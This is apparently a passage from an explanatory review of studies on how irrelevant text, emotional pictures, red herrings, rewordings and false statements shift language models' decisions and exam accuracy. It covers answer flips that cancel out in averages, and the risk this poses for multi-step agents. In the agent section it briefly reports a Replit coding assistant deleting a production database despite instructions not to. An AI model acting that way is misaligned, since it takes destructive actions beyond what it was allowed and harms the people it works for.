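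The spacing of a sentence can also affect a model's choices. In a separate check on young and old people, Blandfort and colleagues rewrote the user's stated preference in ten ways, some of which kept every word. When the user preferred to save the old, Llama chose the young in 26.6% of its replies to the original wording, 11.4% with extra spaces and 7.5% in lower case. With extra spaces, DeepSeek's rate fell from 44.6% to 35.2%, while GPT-5.2's barely moved, from 69.9% to 68.6%. Extra spaces carry no more information than random characters do, but they changed how strongly Llama and DeepSeek followed a relevant request. This check doesn't show that extra spaces can change a decision without such a request.

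Irrelevant text can have larger effects when it is emotional. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotionally charged passages to everyday moral scenarios without changing any fact that bears on the right answer. The passages shifted models' judgments by over 30% in some cases, even where the right answer was fairly clear. Because the passages are meaningful, these results don't show how models respond to gibberish. The remark about the color purple is also mildly emotional, but it moved GPT-5.2 with reasoning by only 0.11.

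The wrong equation shifted GPT-5.2's choices by about 0.5 in log-odds, more than any of the four irrelevant sentences did with reasoning on. But these figures cover different choices. The equation's figure covers only the choice between rich and poor people, where GPT-5.2 is least consistent. The sentences' figures are averages that also include age and gender, where it nearly always saves the larger group. A fair comparison would need the sentences' results for the choice between rich and poor people alone.

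## Do economic choices shift too?

Several research groups have given language models the standard tasks that economists use to study decisions about money, including gambles, investments and the division of a sum between two people. In one experiment with gambles, three of four recent models made almost the same choices under most of the added sentences, but Claude Opus 5 did not. In another experiment, mostly older models changed their investments after being shown unrelated pictures.

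In these experiments, researchers added irrelevant sentences, emotional pictures or misleading passages, or reworded the task. All of these changes carry meaning, and none of the experiments used gibberish or a wrong equation. The direct counterpart to the life-saving test would put random characters in front of a lottery, a division of money or a purchase, but that experiment is missing.

### Thirty additions to a gamble

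In one part of their study, Mikaelson and colleagues put a sentence, or in one case a short paragraph, between the instructions and the two options (a 50% chance of 20 credits or a sure payment of 5 to 15). Their 31 versions of the prompt include the original, so there are 30 additions, in six families.

| What the addition is about | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's choices | 3 | "Most people choose the certain amount in questions like this." |
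| Who will see the answer | 3 | "My poker group will see your answer." |
| What the credits are worth | 9 | "The Tokens have no use; they are simply the score." |
| The purpose of the exercise | 6 | "This is a gambling simulation." |
| The model's past choices | 3 | "Last time, you chose the certain option, and it worked out well." |
| Nothing to do with the choice (distractors) | 6 | "Hi! Hope you're doing well." |

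Only the distractors are strictly irrelevant. Some of the other additions could reasonably affect the choice. If a financial advisor will review the answer, the user may want a cautious one. The accounts of past choices are invented, and even a true one would be a poor reason to choose differently, because a lucky gamble last time doesn't change a stated 50% chance this time.

The researchers ran this test on four recent models with each provider's default reasoning setting. The table shows how much each model's certainty equivalent varied, in credits. The first row gives the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same prompt. The other rows give the largest difference between versions of the prompt.

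| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Every row measures variation, so a larger number means less stability, and Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on all six measures. Mikaelson and colleagues mistakenly call it "substantially more stable" than the others. They confirm in the caption to a later figure that lower values mean more stable behavior, and elsewhere they describe the other three models as almost perfectly stable.

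Chance can't explain the 0.907-credit spread for Opus 5. The researchers calculate the figure for repeated runs by multiplying the standard error of the certainty equivalent by $\sqrt{n}$. If $n$ is the 50 replies they collected at each amount, the standard error is about 0.04 credits, and noise alone would rarely produce a spread above 0.2 credits.

The cause of Opus 5's shift is much less clear. The figure pools all six families, so the cause could be the advisor, the charity or the day of the week. Comparison with the other rows suggests that the sentences' content may not have mattered much. Rewording the prompt without changing its information, for example into archaic English ("Behold, a choice is set before thee"), moved Opus 5 by 0.860 credits. Swapping the order of the two options moved it by 0.950. Opus 5 seems to respond to many small changes in the prompt, including an added sentence.

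The other three models show almost no effect, but the table could miss a large effect from a few versions. Its figures for rewordings and added sentences cover only the 80% of versions whose certainty equivalents lie closest together, which leaves out about six of the 31. Those six could be the six distractors, but it would be odd if a greeting and a remark about Tuesday changed a model's choices while charity donations and poker groups did not.

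### Why a calculation leaves little room

The researchers suggest that recent models are stable because they calculate the gamble's expected value, or average payoff, which is 10 credits. They then take the sure payment if it exceeds 10 credits and the gamble if it doesn't. This calculation doesn't use the day of the week, so an added sentence can change the choice only if it causes an arithmetic mistake or leads the model to use a different rule.

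A cautious model has no such fixed answer. Mikaelson and colleagues write the certainty equivalent as

$$\text{CE} = \text{EV} - \kappa\sigma,$$

where EV is the expected value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoff and $\kappa$ is the price that the model puts on risk. For this gamble $\sigma$ is 10 credits. A model that maximizes expected value has a $\kappa$ of 0. A cautious model needs some positive $\kappa$, but nothing in the prompt determines whether it should be 0.05 or 0.15. A sentence that raised $\kappa$ by only 0.09 would lower the certainty equivalent by 0.9 credits, which is about the whole range of Opus 5.

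When the sure payment is exactly 10 credits, the two options have the same expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent is about 9.5, so it takes the sure payment in that case. If an added sentence had made it choose the gamble instead, the estimate would have risen to about 10.5. The zero in the table means that this did not happen under most of the sentences. So GPT-5.6 Sol also breaks ties consistently, which maximizing expected value does not require.

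Some evidence beyond this one gamble supports the explanation. Across a series of fifteen OpenAI models, stability and risk neutrality mostly rose together. In realistic scenarios where models were cautious, the effect of changing the prompt varied with the type of bad outcome. When the bad outcome was a smaller amount, such as less revenue or fewer trips, prompt changes moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the scale. When it triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, the certainty equivalent moved by 1% to 6%, although the models were just as far from maximizing expected value.

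The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation gives it one clear rule, whether that rule is "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close". This fits GPT-5.2's behavior in the life-saving choices, where it nearly always followed the numbers except when wealth gave it a second consideration. But the comparison rests on three scenarios of each kind, and in some of the unstable ones, most of the change came from adding "your goal is to maximize X", an instruction that should affect the choice.

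A model can also be stable because it ignores too much, so indifference to irrelevant sentences doesn't prove that it can tell what is relevant. In a related experiment with the same gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 credits whether it was choosing for itself, for a human or for another AI, even when each credit was worth ten dollars to the human. Opus 5 was more cautious for a human (7.98) than for itself (9.10). Since most people dislike risk, the extra caution may well be the better choice.

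In gambles over dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk.

### Unrelated pictures before an investment

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) tested a harder choice, in which the model has to estimate the odds from the payoffs so far. The model chooses between a bond and a stock six times in one conversation, for hypothetical payoffs. The bond always pays $3. The stock pays either $10 or −$10, and the model isn't told whether the stock is good (a 75% chance of the gain) or bad (a 25% chance). After each choice, the model is shown the stock's payoff.

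The task has a correct answer for anyone who wants to maximize the average payoff. After $n$ payoffs, of which $k$ were gains, the probability that the stock is good is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}.$$

The stock's expected payoff is then $10p - 5$ dollars, so it beats the bond only if $p$ is above 80%. One gain raises $p$ to only 75%, but two gains in a row raise it to 90%, which is enough to make the stock the better choice.

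Before each choice, the model received one of 691 pictures and described the past events or memories the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a murder scene to a successful marriage proposal, with chairs and lamps as neutral examples. Ten volunteers rated the emotional tone of each picture from −2 to +2. The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each completed 100 six-choice conversations, or about 4,800 choices in all.

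Replacing negative pictures with positive ones raised the share of choices for the stock by 16.8 percentage points. The effect also appeared with pictures of sport, so it does not depend on images of money or falling markets. Zheng found similar results with older models from Anthropic and Google. A reader could predict the direction of this shift from the pictures, since happy ones led to more risk-taking, but could not do so for the shifts after random strings.

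The models' stated probabilities hardly changed. After each payoff, the models estimated the probability that the stock was good, and these estimates averaged 49%, compared with a correct average of 50%. Zheng concludes that the pictures affect how a model turns its beliefs into choices, but not the beliefs themselves.

The order of the questions weakens this conclusion. The model invested soon after describing the picture, but it estimated the probability only after also seeing the latest payoff, which gave it fresh and relevant evidence. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture shifted both the estimate and the choice. He reads this as further evidence that the memories drive the effect. It also suggests that the delay after the picture had partly protected the models' beliefs.

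The models also departed from the best strategy for reasons unrelated to the pictures. They bought the stock 46% of the time. If good and bad stocks are equally common, a model that maximized its average payoff would buy only after at least two more gains than losses, or about 21% of the time. The models' choices still didn't match their beliefs when Zheng removed the pictures.

The picture seems to affect the choice through the text that the model wrote about it. Once Zheng accounts for the emotional tone of that text, the tone of the picture no longer has a statistically significant relation to the choice. Even with the same picture, models bought the stock more often after describing a happier memory. The whole conversation stays in the model's context, so its input when it invests includes the cheerful or gloomy paragraph it wrote. A picture might have a smaller effect if the model weren't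 asked to describe a memory.

This makes the experiment weak evidence about the effects of gibberish. A random string has no obvious emotional tone and doesn't bring a championship to mind. The closest things to an empty picture in the experiment are photographs of furniture on a white background, which still have a subject.

Zheng also changed the emotional tone through training instead of the prompt. He trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on about 4,000 positive fictional restaurant reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. The copy trained on positive reviews then chose the stock 51% of the time, and the other copy chose it 42% of the time. The gap was wider with fictional financial news, at 59% and 34%. Training changes a model permanently, so these results are weak evidence for the size of any effect from a prompt, but they show that emotional text on an unrelated subject can change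 how much risk a model takes.

### Rewording a division of money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who cannot refuse. People give away about 28% on average. There is no correct answer, but a model's split should not depend on which of two equivalent wordings is in the prompt.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each version ten times to eight models that are now old, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They also varied the amount, the currency and the system message.

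Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek and Claude rarely moved far from an equal split in any condition, while Gemini and Grok, and to a lesser extent Mixtral, were erratic. Gemini's split varied with subtle differences in wording, and was far more generous when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Both names are meaningful, but they refer to the same currency, so this shift breaks the invariance norm as clearly as one caused by a random string would.

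Long system messages had larger effects than short ones. The researchers used several commercial chatbots' system messages, which describe how an assistant should behave in general. Several models gave away more money when given the system message from DeepSeek's product. This is the closest the study comes to adding irrelevant context, though instructions to be helpful may be relevant to generosity.

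These results are hard to state precisely because Einwiller and colleagues present them mainly as plots and describe them inconsistently. For example, they list Llama both among the models that became more generous with certain system messages and among those that did not change significantly. Each model also extracted the numbers from its own free-form replies, so some of the erratic splits could be extraction errors. Each wording had only ten replies at a temperature of 1.0, so the pooled results mix the effect of wording with sampling noise.

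An equal split is a simple rule with one answer, so it could keep a model's choices stable, as expected value does. But the rule applies only if the model treats the task as sharing. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave similar games to open-weight models, most of them fairly small. They also tended to split the money equally. When the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Even switching from the first person to the third systematically changed their choices.

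Such a disguise is very different from an irrelevant sentence. People have good reasons to share a gift and no similar reason to give away money at an exchange counter, so a model that treats the two cases differently may be reading the prompt correctly. Cook and colleagues show that a model's apparent fairness depends on the situation described in the prompt, but not that unrelated text can change it.

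The answer format can also change a model's choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, on games about sharing, cooperation and risk. When the models had to pick from a list instead of naming an amount freely, the answers of all four changed significantly in about half of the games. In separate budgeting tasks, the change of format made two smaller models' choices less consistent with one another but did not affect the consistency of GPT-4o or DeepSeek. So a model can choose consistently within one format and still give different answers in another.

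### A misleading passage in an economics exam

The largest of these experiments measures accuracy rather than preferences. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but is not needed for the solution. The red herrings had a median length of 37 words, compared with 226 for the problems.

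Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, so the example here is invented. A problem might ask for the price at which a monopolist earns the most profit, with a red herring about how much the firm paid for its factory ten years ago. That money is gone whatever price the firm sets, so it should not affect the answer, but a careless student might add it to the costs.

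Each model answered every version five times at a temperature of 0, and another model graded the answers against a verified solution. The models answered 58.7% of the problems correctly without the red herring, and adding it lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. The standard error, which allows for differences between problems and between models, is 2.7 points, so the true average effect is probably between 7 and 18 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, well within its margin of error.

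Half of the prompts also asked for a complete explanation. This raised accuracy by about 6 points overall but did not detectably reduce the effect of the red herring. Reasoning did not detectably reduce it either. The red herring lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in models that reason by default and by 13.9 points in models without a reasoning mode, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

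The share of responses with correct reasoning fell by 12 percentage points, almost as much as the share with correct answers. But the final answer still followed from the model's reasoning about as often as before (84.6% of responses, down from 85.9%). The models mostly reasoned coherently about the wrong problem, so a reader who checked only whether an answer matched its reasoning would miss the error.

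Akimitsu also asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem without solving it. They rated the versions with a red herring slightly easier, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). The red herring lowered accuracy more on problems that the models considered easy, by 17.6 points in the quarter of cases with the lowest difficulty ratings, compared with 6.1 points in the quarter with the highest. Part of this gap arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse on it, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

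A model can mistakenly use a red herring in its solution. The factory's price, for example, is in the right currency and can be put into a formula. Random characters contain nothing the model could use this way, so we can't use the 12.3-point loss to predict how gibberish would affect scores on the same exam. The loss also doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevance, which would require a third version of each problem with 37 words about igneous rocks in place of the red herring.

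## Why can average accuracy hold steady while single answers flip?

Gibberish in front of an exam question usually has little effect on a model's average accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found that it changes how often the model gets particular questions right. Some questions become harder and others easier, and these changes mostly cancel out in the average. By contrast, Akimitsu's red herrings lowered accuracy in 37 of 38 models.

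### The experiment

The researchers tested eight models on 1,690 questions from four benchmarks: 500 from MMLU-Pro, 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from many fields), and 500 from SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple choice, while HLE and SimpleQA require an open answer.

The added text was 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words. Each model answered each question 20 times in each condition, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers, about 540,000 in total. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and used the lowest reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which always reason. The prompt asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", so a model could still do some reasoning in its reply.

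Each cell of the table shows the change in average accuracy, then INS, then WTD for the worst 10% of questions. All figures are in percentage points, and INS and WTD are corrected for noise.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
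| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
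| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

Average accuracy moved by at most one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. It moved by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. INS was larger than the change in average accuracy in every combination except gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. That result can't be quite right, because the average size of the individual changes can't be smaller than the change in the average. Most likely the noise correction removed too much, so the low INS is poor evidence that gpt-oss-120b is stable.

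### Gains and losses

INS and the change in the average together show how much a model gained and how much it lost. If $G$ is the total gain and $L$ the total loss, both averaged over all questions, then $G - L = \Delta$ and $G + L = \text{INS}$, so

$$G = \frac{\text{INS} + \Delta}{2}, \qquad L = \frac{\text{INS} - \Delta}{2}.$$

GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro both with and without the pseudo-words, so its INS of 4.3 splits evenly into about 2.15 points of gains and 2.15 points of losses. The split is only approximate because noise was subtracted from the INS figures. On the 50 questions where GPT-4.1's accuracy fell most, the average drop was 19.7 points.

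Mistral Large 3 mostly loses accuracy. On GPQA, gains of about 4 points and losses of about 7 lowered its average by only three points. But on the worst tenth of questions, just 19 of them, its accuracy fell by 53.2 points, the largest WTD in the study. In the split-sample check, the fall was 61.7 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 75).

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest INS in the study, 13.6 on GPQA, of which about 11 points are gains and 2.5 are losses. With the pseudo-words added, its average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.7%, and it went from scoring below GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b to scoring above all three. On SimpleQA, however, Gemini lost more than it gained, and its score on its worst tenth of questions fell by 34.4 points. A high INS therefore doesn't show whether the added text helped or harmed.

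Most questions hardly changed. The tenth of questions that gained most and the tenth that lost most account for 88.3% of the total change. Noise produces much the same pattern, so this concentration does not by itself show that a few questions are especially vulnerable. Based on the noise floors for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance alone would put about 96% of the change in those two tenths. This is because models answer most questions the same way every time, so only a minority can change.

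### When accuracy is too low to fall

GPT-4.1 answers only 3.8% of HLE questions correctly without any added text, and a model can't lose accuracy on a question it always gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this a floor effect and warn against reading low figures like GPT-4.1's INS of 1.0 and WTD of 5.4 on HLE as robustness.

The losses look different as a share of the answers the model got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy of 3.8% on 500 questions amounts to 19 correct answers. The 50 worst-affected questions lost an average of 5.4 points each (the WTD), or 2.7 correct answers in total, which is 14% of those 19. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1's WTD was almost four times as high, but the loss was only 2.5% of its correct answers.

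GPT-5.5's results on SimpleQA are better evidence of stability. It answers half of the questions correctly, so there is ample room for answers to flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but its INS is still only 2.4. Grok 4.20 answers 19.5% correctly and has an INS of 4.7.

### Why the changes cancel

The balance between gains and losses is odd, because we would expect a random disturbance to do more harm than good. On a question with four options, a right answer can become wrong in three ways, but a wrong answer can become right in only one.

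*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in compressed models, whose internal numbers are stored less precisely to save memory. Compression usually changed accuracy by two points or less, but it often switched 5% or more of the answers between right and wrong. The models were less confident in their wrong answers. In Llama 2 70B, the most likely option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. The same disturbance therefore changes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. One compression method changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. When a wrong answer changes, it also typically has a better than one-in-three chance of becoming right, because the remaining options aren't equally plausible.

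Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A disturbance in the prompt changes 5% of the right answers, so three become wrong. It also changes 15% of the wrong answers, which is six, and three of those become right. The score is still 60, although six questions have switched between right and wrong.

The disturbance also has to push in both directions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that compression narrowed the gap between the two leading tokens in close calls about as often as it widened it. Both studies changed the model rather than the prompt, so they show how cancellation can arise but don't prove that it arises this way when a prompt contains gibberish.

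Accuracy can hold steady even when added text shifts a model's answers mostly in one direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated Wikipedia text after yes-or-no questions about pictures. On one benchmark, 9.0% of the answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older open model, changed, but its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The share of "yes" answers fell by 7.9 points, which means that about 8.5% of all answers went from yes to no and only about 0.5% went the other way. Accuracy held steady because about half of the changed answers had been wrong before, so the corrections offset the new errors. The models tested always gave their most likely answer, so sampling noise can't explain the changes.

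Accuracy fell in most of the other combinations of model and benchmark tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *MM-SystemOneBias*. Reordering the options changed 24.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, while adding background material from unrelated questions lowered the accuracy of all 13 models. Newly correct and newly wrong answers therefore often cancel out, but not always, and a stable average is not evidence that a model ignored the added text.

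### Which errors appear and disappear

Zhang and colleagues print GPT-5.4's replies to a question that asks which of ten listed letters is a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. Without added text, GPT-5.4 picked Z, which lacks that symmetry but isn't a vowel. After the pseudo-words, it picked E, the correct answer.

Another question is 22 / 2 + 9, and both printed replies begin with the wrong option, 19. Without added text, GPT-5.4 then calculated 11 + 9 = 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option. After the pseudo-words, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its first answer. Each reply is a single random sample, so the two illustrate the errors but don't show how often each occurs.

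To count the errors, the researchers took every question on which GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. For each question, they drew five pairs of replies, each with one right and one wrong, and GPT-5.5 labelled the errors in the wrong one. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each error, first for questions where accuracy rose (errors that the added text removed) and then for questions where it fell (errors that the text introduced).

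| Benchmark | Solved the wrong problem | Relied on a wrong fact | Applied a wrong rule | Calculated wrongly | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1 / 6.3 | 21.1 / 7.4 | 21.1 / 24.7 | 36.8 / 61.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPQA | 18.9 / 4.8 | 24.4 / 26.7 | 33.3 / 25.7 | 23.3 / 42.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| HLE | 31.4 / 19.4 | 12.9 / 34.4 | 42.9 / 38.8 | 12.9 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| SimpleQA | 2.1 / 0.8 | 97.9 / 96.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.2 |

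The kind of error depends mostly on the subject matter. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors are wrong facts. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as second in a Champions League group without added text, but named Napoli when pseudo-words were added. On MMLU-Pro, calculation errors are the most common kind among both new and corrected errors, but they make up a much larger share of the new ones.

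GPT-5.4 may calculate worse with added text in the prompt because it writes less. Its replies on MMLU-Pro averaged 142 tokens without the added text and 129 with it. Replies from GPT-5.5, which is more stable, shortened only from 123 to 121. With reasoning off, a model can write out its working only in the reply. Nobody has tested whether the shorter replies cause the errors.

Zhang and colleagues observe that solving the wrong problem is more common among the improved questions on three benchmarks. The samples are too small to conclude from this that gibberish makes GPT-5.4 read more carefully. The percentages are consistent with 19 improved and 38 degraded questions on MMLU-Pro, and 14 and 32 on HLE. On HLE, the pseudo-words would then have removed the error in 22 pairs and introduced it in 31, so in absolute terms GPT-5.4 misread more often with them. Some of the questions must also have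 passed the 20-point threshold by chance.

### Other kinds of text and other lengths

Pseudo-words are useful because they contain almost no information, but few real prompts include them. The researchers therefore tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA with three other kinds of irrelevant context: random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark.

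All four kinds of text made answers unstable. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS on both benchmarks. The researchers think this is probably because their format most resembles the task. This matters for ordinary use because people often ask a chatbot several unrelated questions in one conversation. Pseudo-words produced the highest WTD of the four on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so by that measure no kind of text was the most harmful on both benchmarks.

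The four kinds of text affected some of the same questions. The correlation between their effects averaged 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. These figures may be inflated, because the researchers may have compared all four texts with the same 20 baseline answers. On SimpleQA, chance errors in a shared baseline could alone produce a correlation of about 0.2. Olmo 3 7B provides better evidence because it is an open model, and the researchers read its answer probabilities directly, which avoids sampling noise. The correlation for this model averaged 0.70, but the test used shorter texts and an easier benchmark.

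The researchers also varied the length of the pseudo-word text on MMLU-Pro, from 10 tokens to 10,000. Even 10 tokens, about three invented words, produced some instability in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the effect can't depend entirely on adding thousands of tokens. Longer texts generally had larger effects. GPT-5.4's results on its worst-affected questions kept getting worse up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's WTD levelled off after 100. In the picture tests by Li and colleagues, more text made no clear difference. One unrelated item changed 11.6% of answers on average, and four items changed 11.1%.

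The affected questions also change as the text grows. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens on each question was 0.59, but between the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens it was only 0.08. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.54 to 0.24. Finding the questions that a short string disturbs would therefore give a developer almost no information about which ones GPT-5.4 gets wrong after a long string. The results suggest that a long text does more than strengthen the effect of a short one.

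### What an evaluator would miss

GPT-4.1 averages 78.0% on MMLU-Pro both with and without gibberish in the prompt, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An evaluator who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that the gibberish did nothing. A person who asks one of the 50 worst-affected questions is more likely to get a wrong answer, and gains on other people's questions don't help them.

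*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limits of an average success rate. A model that always fails on the same tasks can have the same rate as one that fails at random, although users of the first model can learn which tasks to avoid. The rate also counts a formatting mistake and the deletion of files as one failure each.

A choice rate is also an average. In the life-saving test by Blandfort and colleagues, each rate pools 100 combinations of group sizes. If a random string made DeepSeek more likely to save three poor people over four rich ones, but less likely to save five poor people over six rich ones, the overall rate could stay the same. Individual choices may therefore have changed even where the rate did not shift significantly. The experiment collected only eight replies for each combination, too few to detect most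 such changes.

Zhang and colleagues argue that flips matter most for agents, because a change at one step may trigger an irreversible action or carry over into later decisions. They did not test this claim, since they used standalone questions whose answers had no consequences. They leave it to future work to measure how instability builds up over many steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that irrelevant text in an agent's context spoils 2% of steps that would otherwise have gone right. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one spoiled step in a 50-step task is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Improvements at other steps don't offset these errors as they would in an exam score, because having picked a better search term earlier doesn't make up for deleting the wrong file.

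The risk for real agents could be smaller or larger than in this calculation. They usually reason before they act, which reduces the instability, and they can often notice and repair a mistake. But the old log stays in the context from one step to the next, so an agent may repeat an error. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, though they don't attribute this to irrelevant text.

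## Does it matter that a statement is false?

The equation that ended in 111 changed GPT-5.2's choices between rich and poor people more than random characters did, but the experiment can't show that the model reacted to the equation being false. There are three separate questions about false text, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. Does a false statement unrelated to the question change the answer because it is false? Does false text make a model's later answers less accurate? Does a model accept a false claim that bears on its decision?

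### A falsehood unrelated to the question

The wrong equation added digits, arithmetic and a falsehood all at once, and Blandfort and colleagues report no true equation for comparison. A true version ending in 8 would also change the number, so a better experiment would swap the results of two equations:

| Expression | Result given as 8 | Result given as 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 * 3 + 4/2 | true | false |
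| 3 * 3 + 4/2 | false | true |

Each expression and each result appears once in a true equation and once in a false one. Let $f_{ij}$ be the rate of saving the poor with expression $i$ and result $j$. The effect of falsity is then

$$F = \frac{f_{12} + f_{21}}{2} - \frac{f_{11} + f_{22}}{2}.$$

If the number 11 shifts the choice towards the rich, it does so in one true and one false equation, so the effect cancels out. To test the other explanations, one further condition would add only the digits, and another would add an expression without a result. If all the added texts shift the choice equally, falsity and arithmetic are both irrelevant. If the four equations have the same effect and the digits alone have none, the arithmetic is the cause. Falsity matters only if $F$ differs from zero.

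With 800 replies to each equation and a choice rate near 65%, this design would detect a falsity effect of five percentage points about four times in five. Detecting a three-point effect equally often would take about 2,000 replies to each equation.

The falsity of a statement can only matter if the model detects it. The product of 4,817 and 3,962 is 19,084,954. Changing one of the middle digits makes the equation false, but a model that answers immediately probably can't detect the error. If falsity itself changes the model's decisions, obvious errors should have a larger effect than hidden ones. But obvious errors are also unusual text, so the experiment should include equally surprising true statements.

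*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing test. GPT-2 XL and four Llama models read either a true sentence, such as "Japan is in Asia", or a false one, such as "Japan is in Africa", and then completed a sentence about a different country, such as "Greece is located in". Both kinds of sentence raised the score of their own final word as a possible answer, but the false sentences raised it more, so "Africa" gained more from the false sentence than "Asia" did from the true one.

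This is some evidence that falsity can matter, but we can infer little from it about the wrong equation. The sentences about Japan have the same form as the question and offer a possible answer to it, while 111 is not a possible answer to a question about whom to save. The effect was measured on the score of one word, which can rise a lot without changing the answer. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the false sentences were also more surprising than the true ones.

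*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended this work to whole sentences and 26 models. Including a sentence in the prompt made it a more likely reply, even when it was false. But for a question about Tokyo, the true sentence was about another city ("Paris is part of France"), while the false one was about Tokyo itself ("Tokyo is part of France"). The sentences differed in relevance as well as truth, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of falsity.

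### Whether errors spread to later answers

In 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues suggested that a model given false text should predict more false text, because it is trained to imitate text whether or not the text is correct. They found that most of the models they tested were robust to a series of wrong answers in the prompt. Two later tests by an independent blogger, both on models that are now long out of date, found larger effects.

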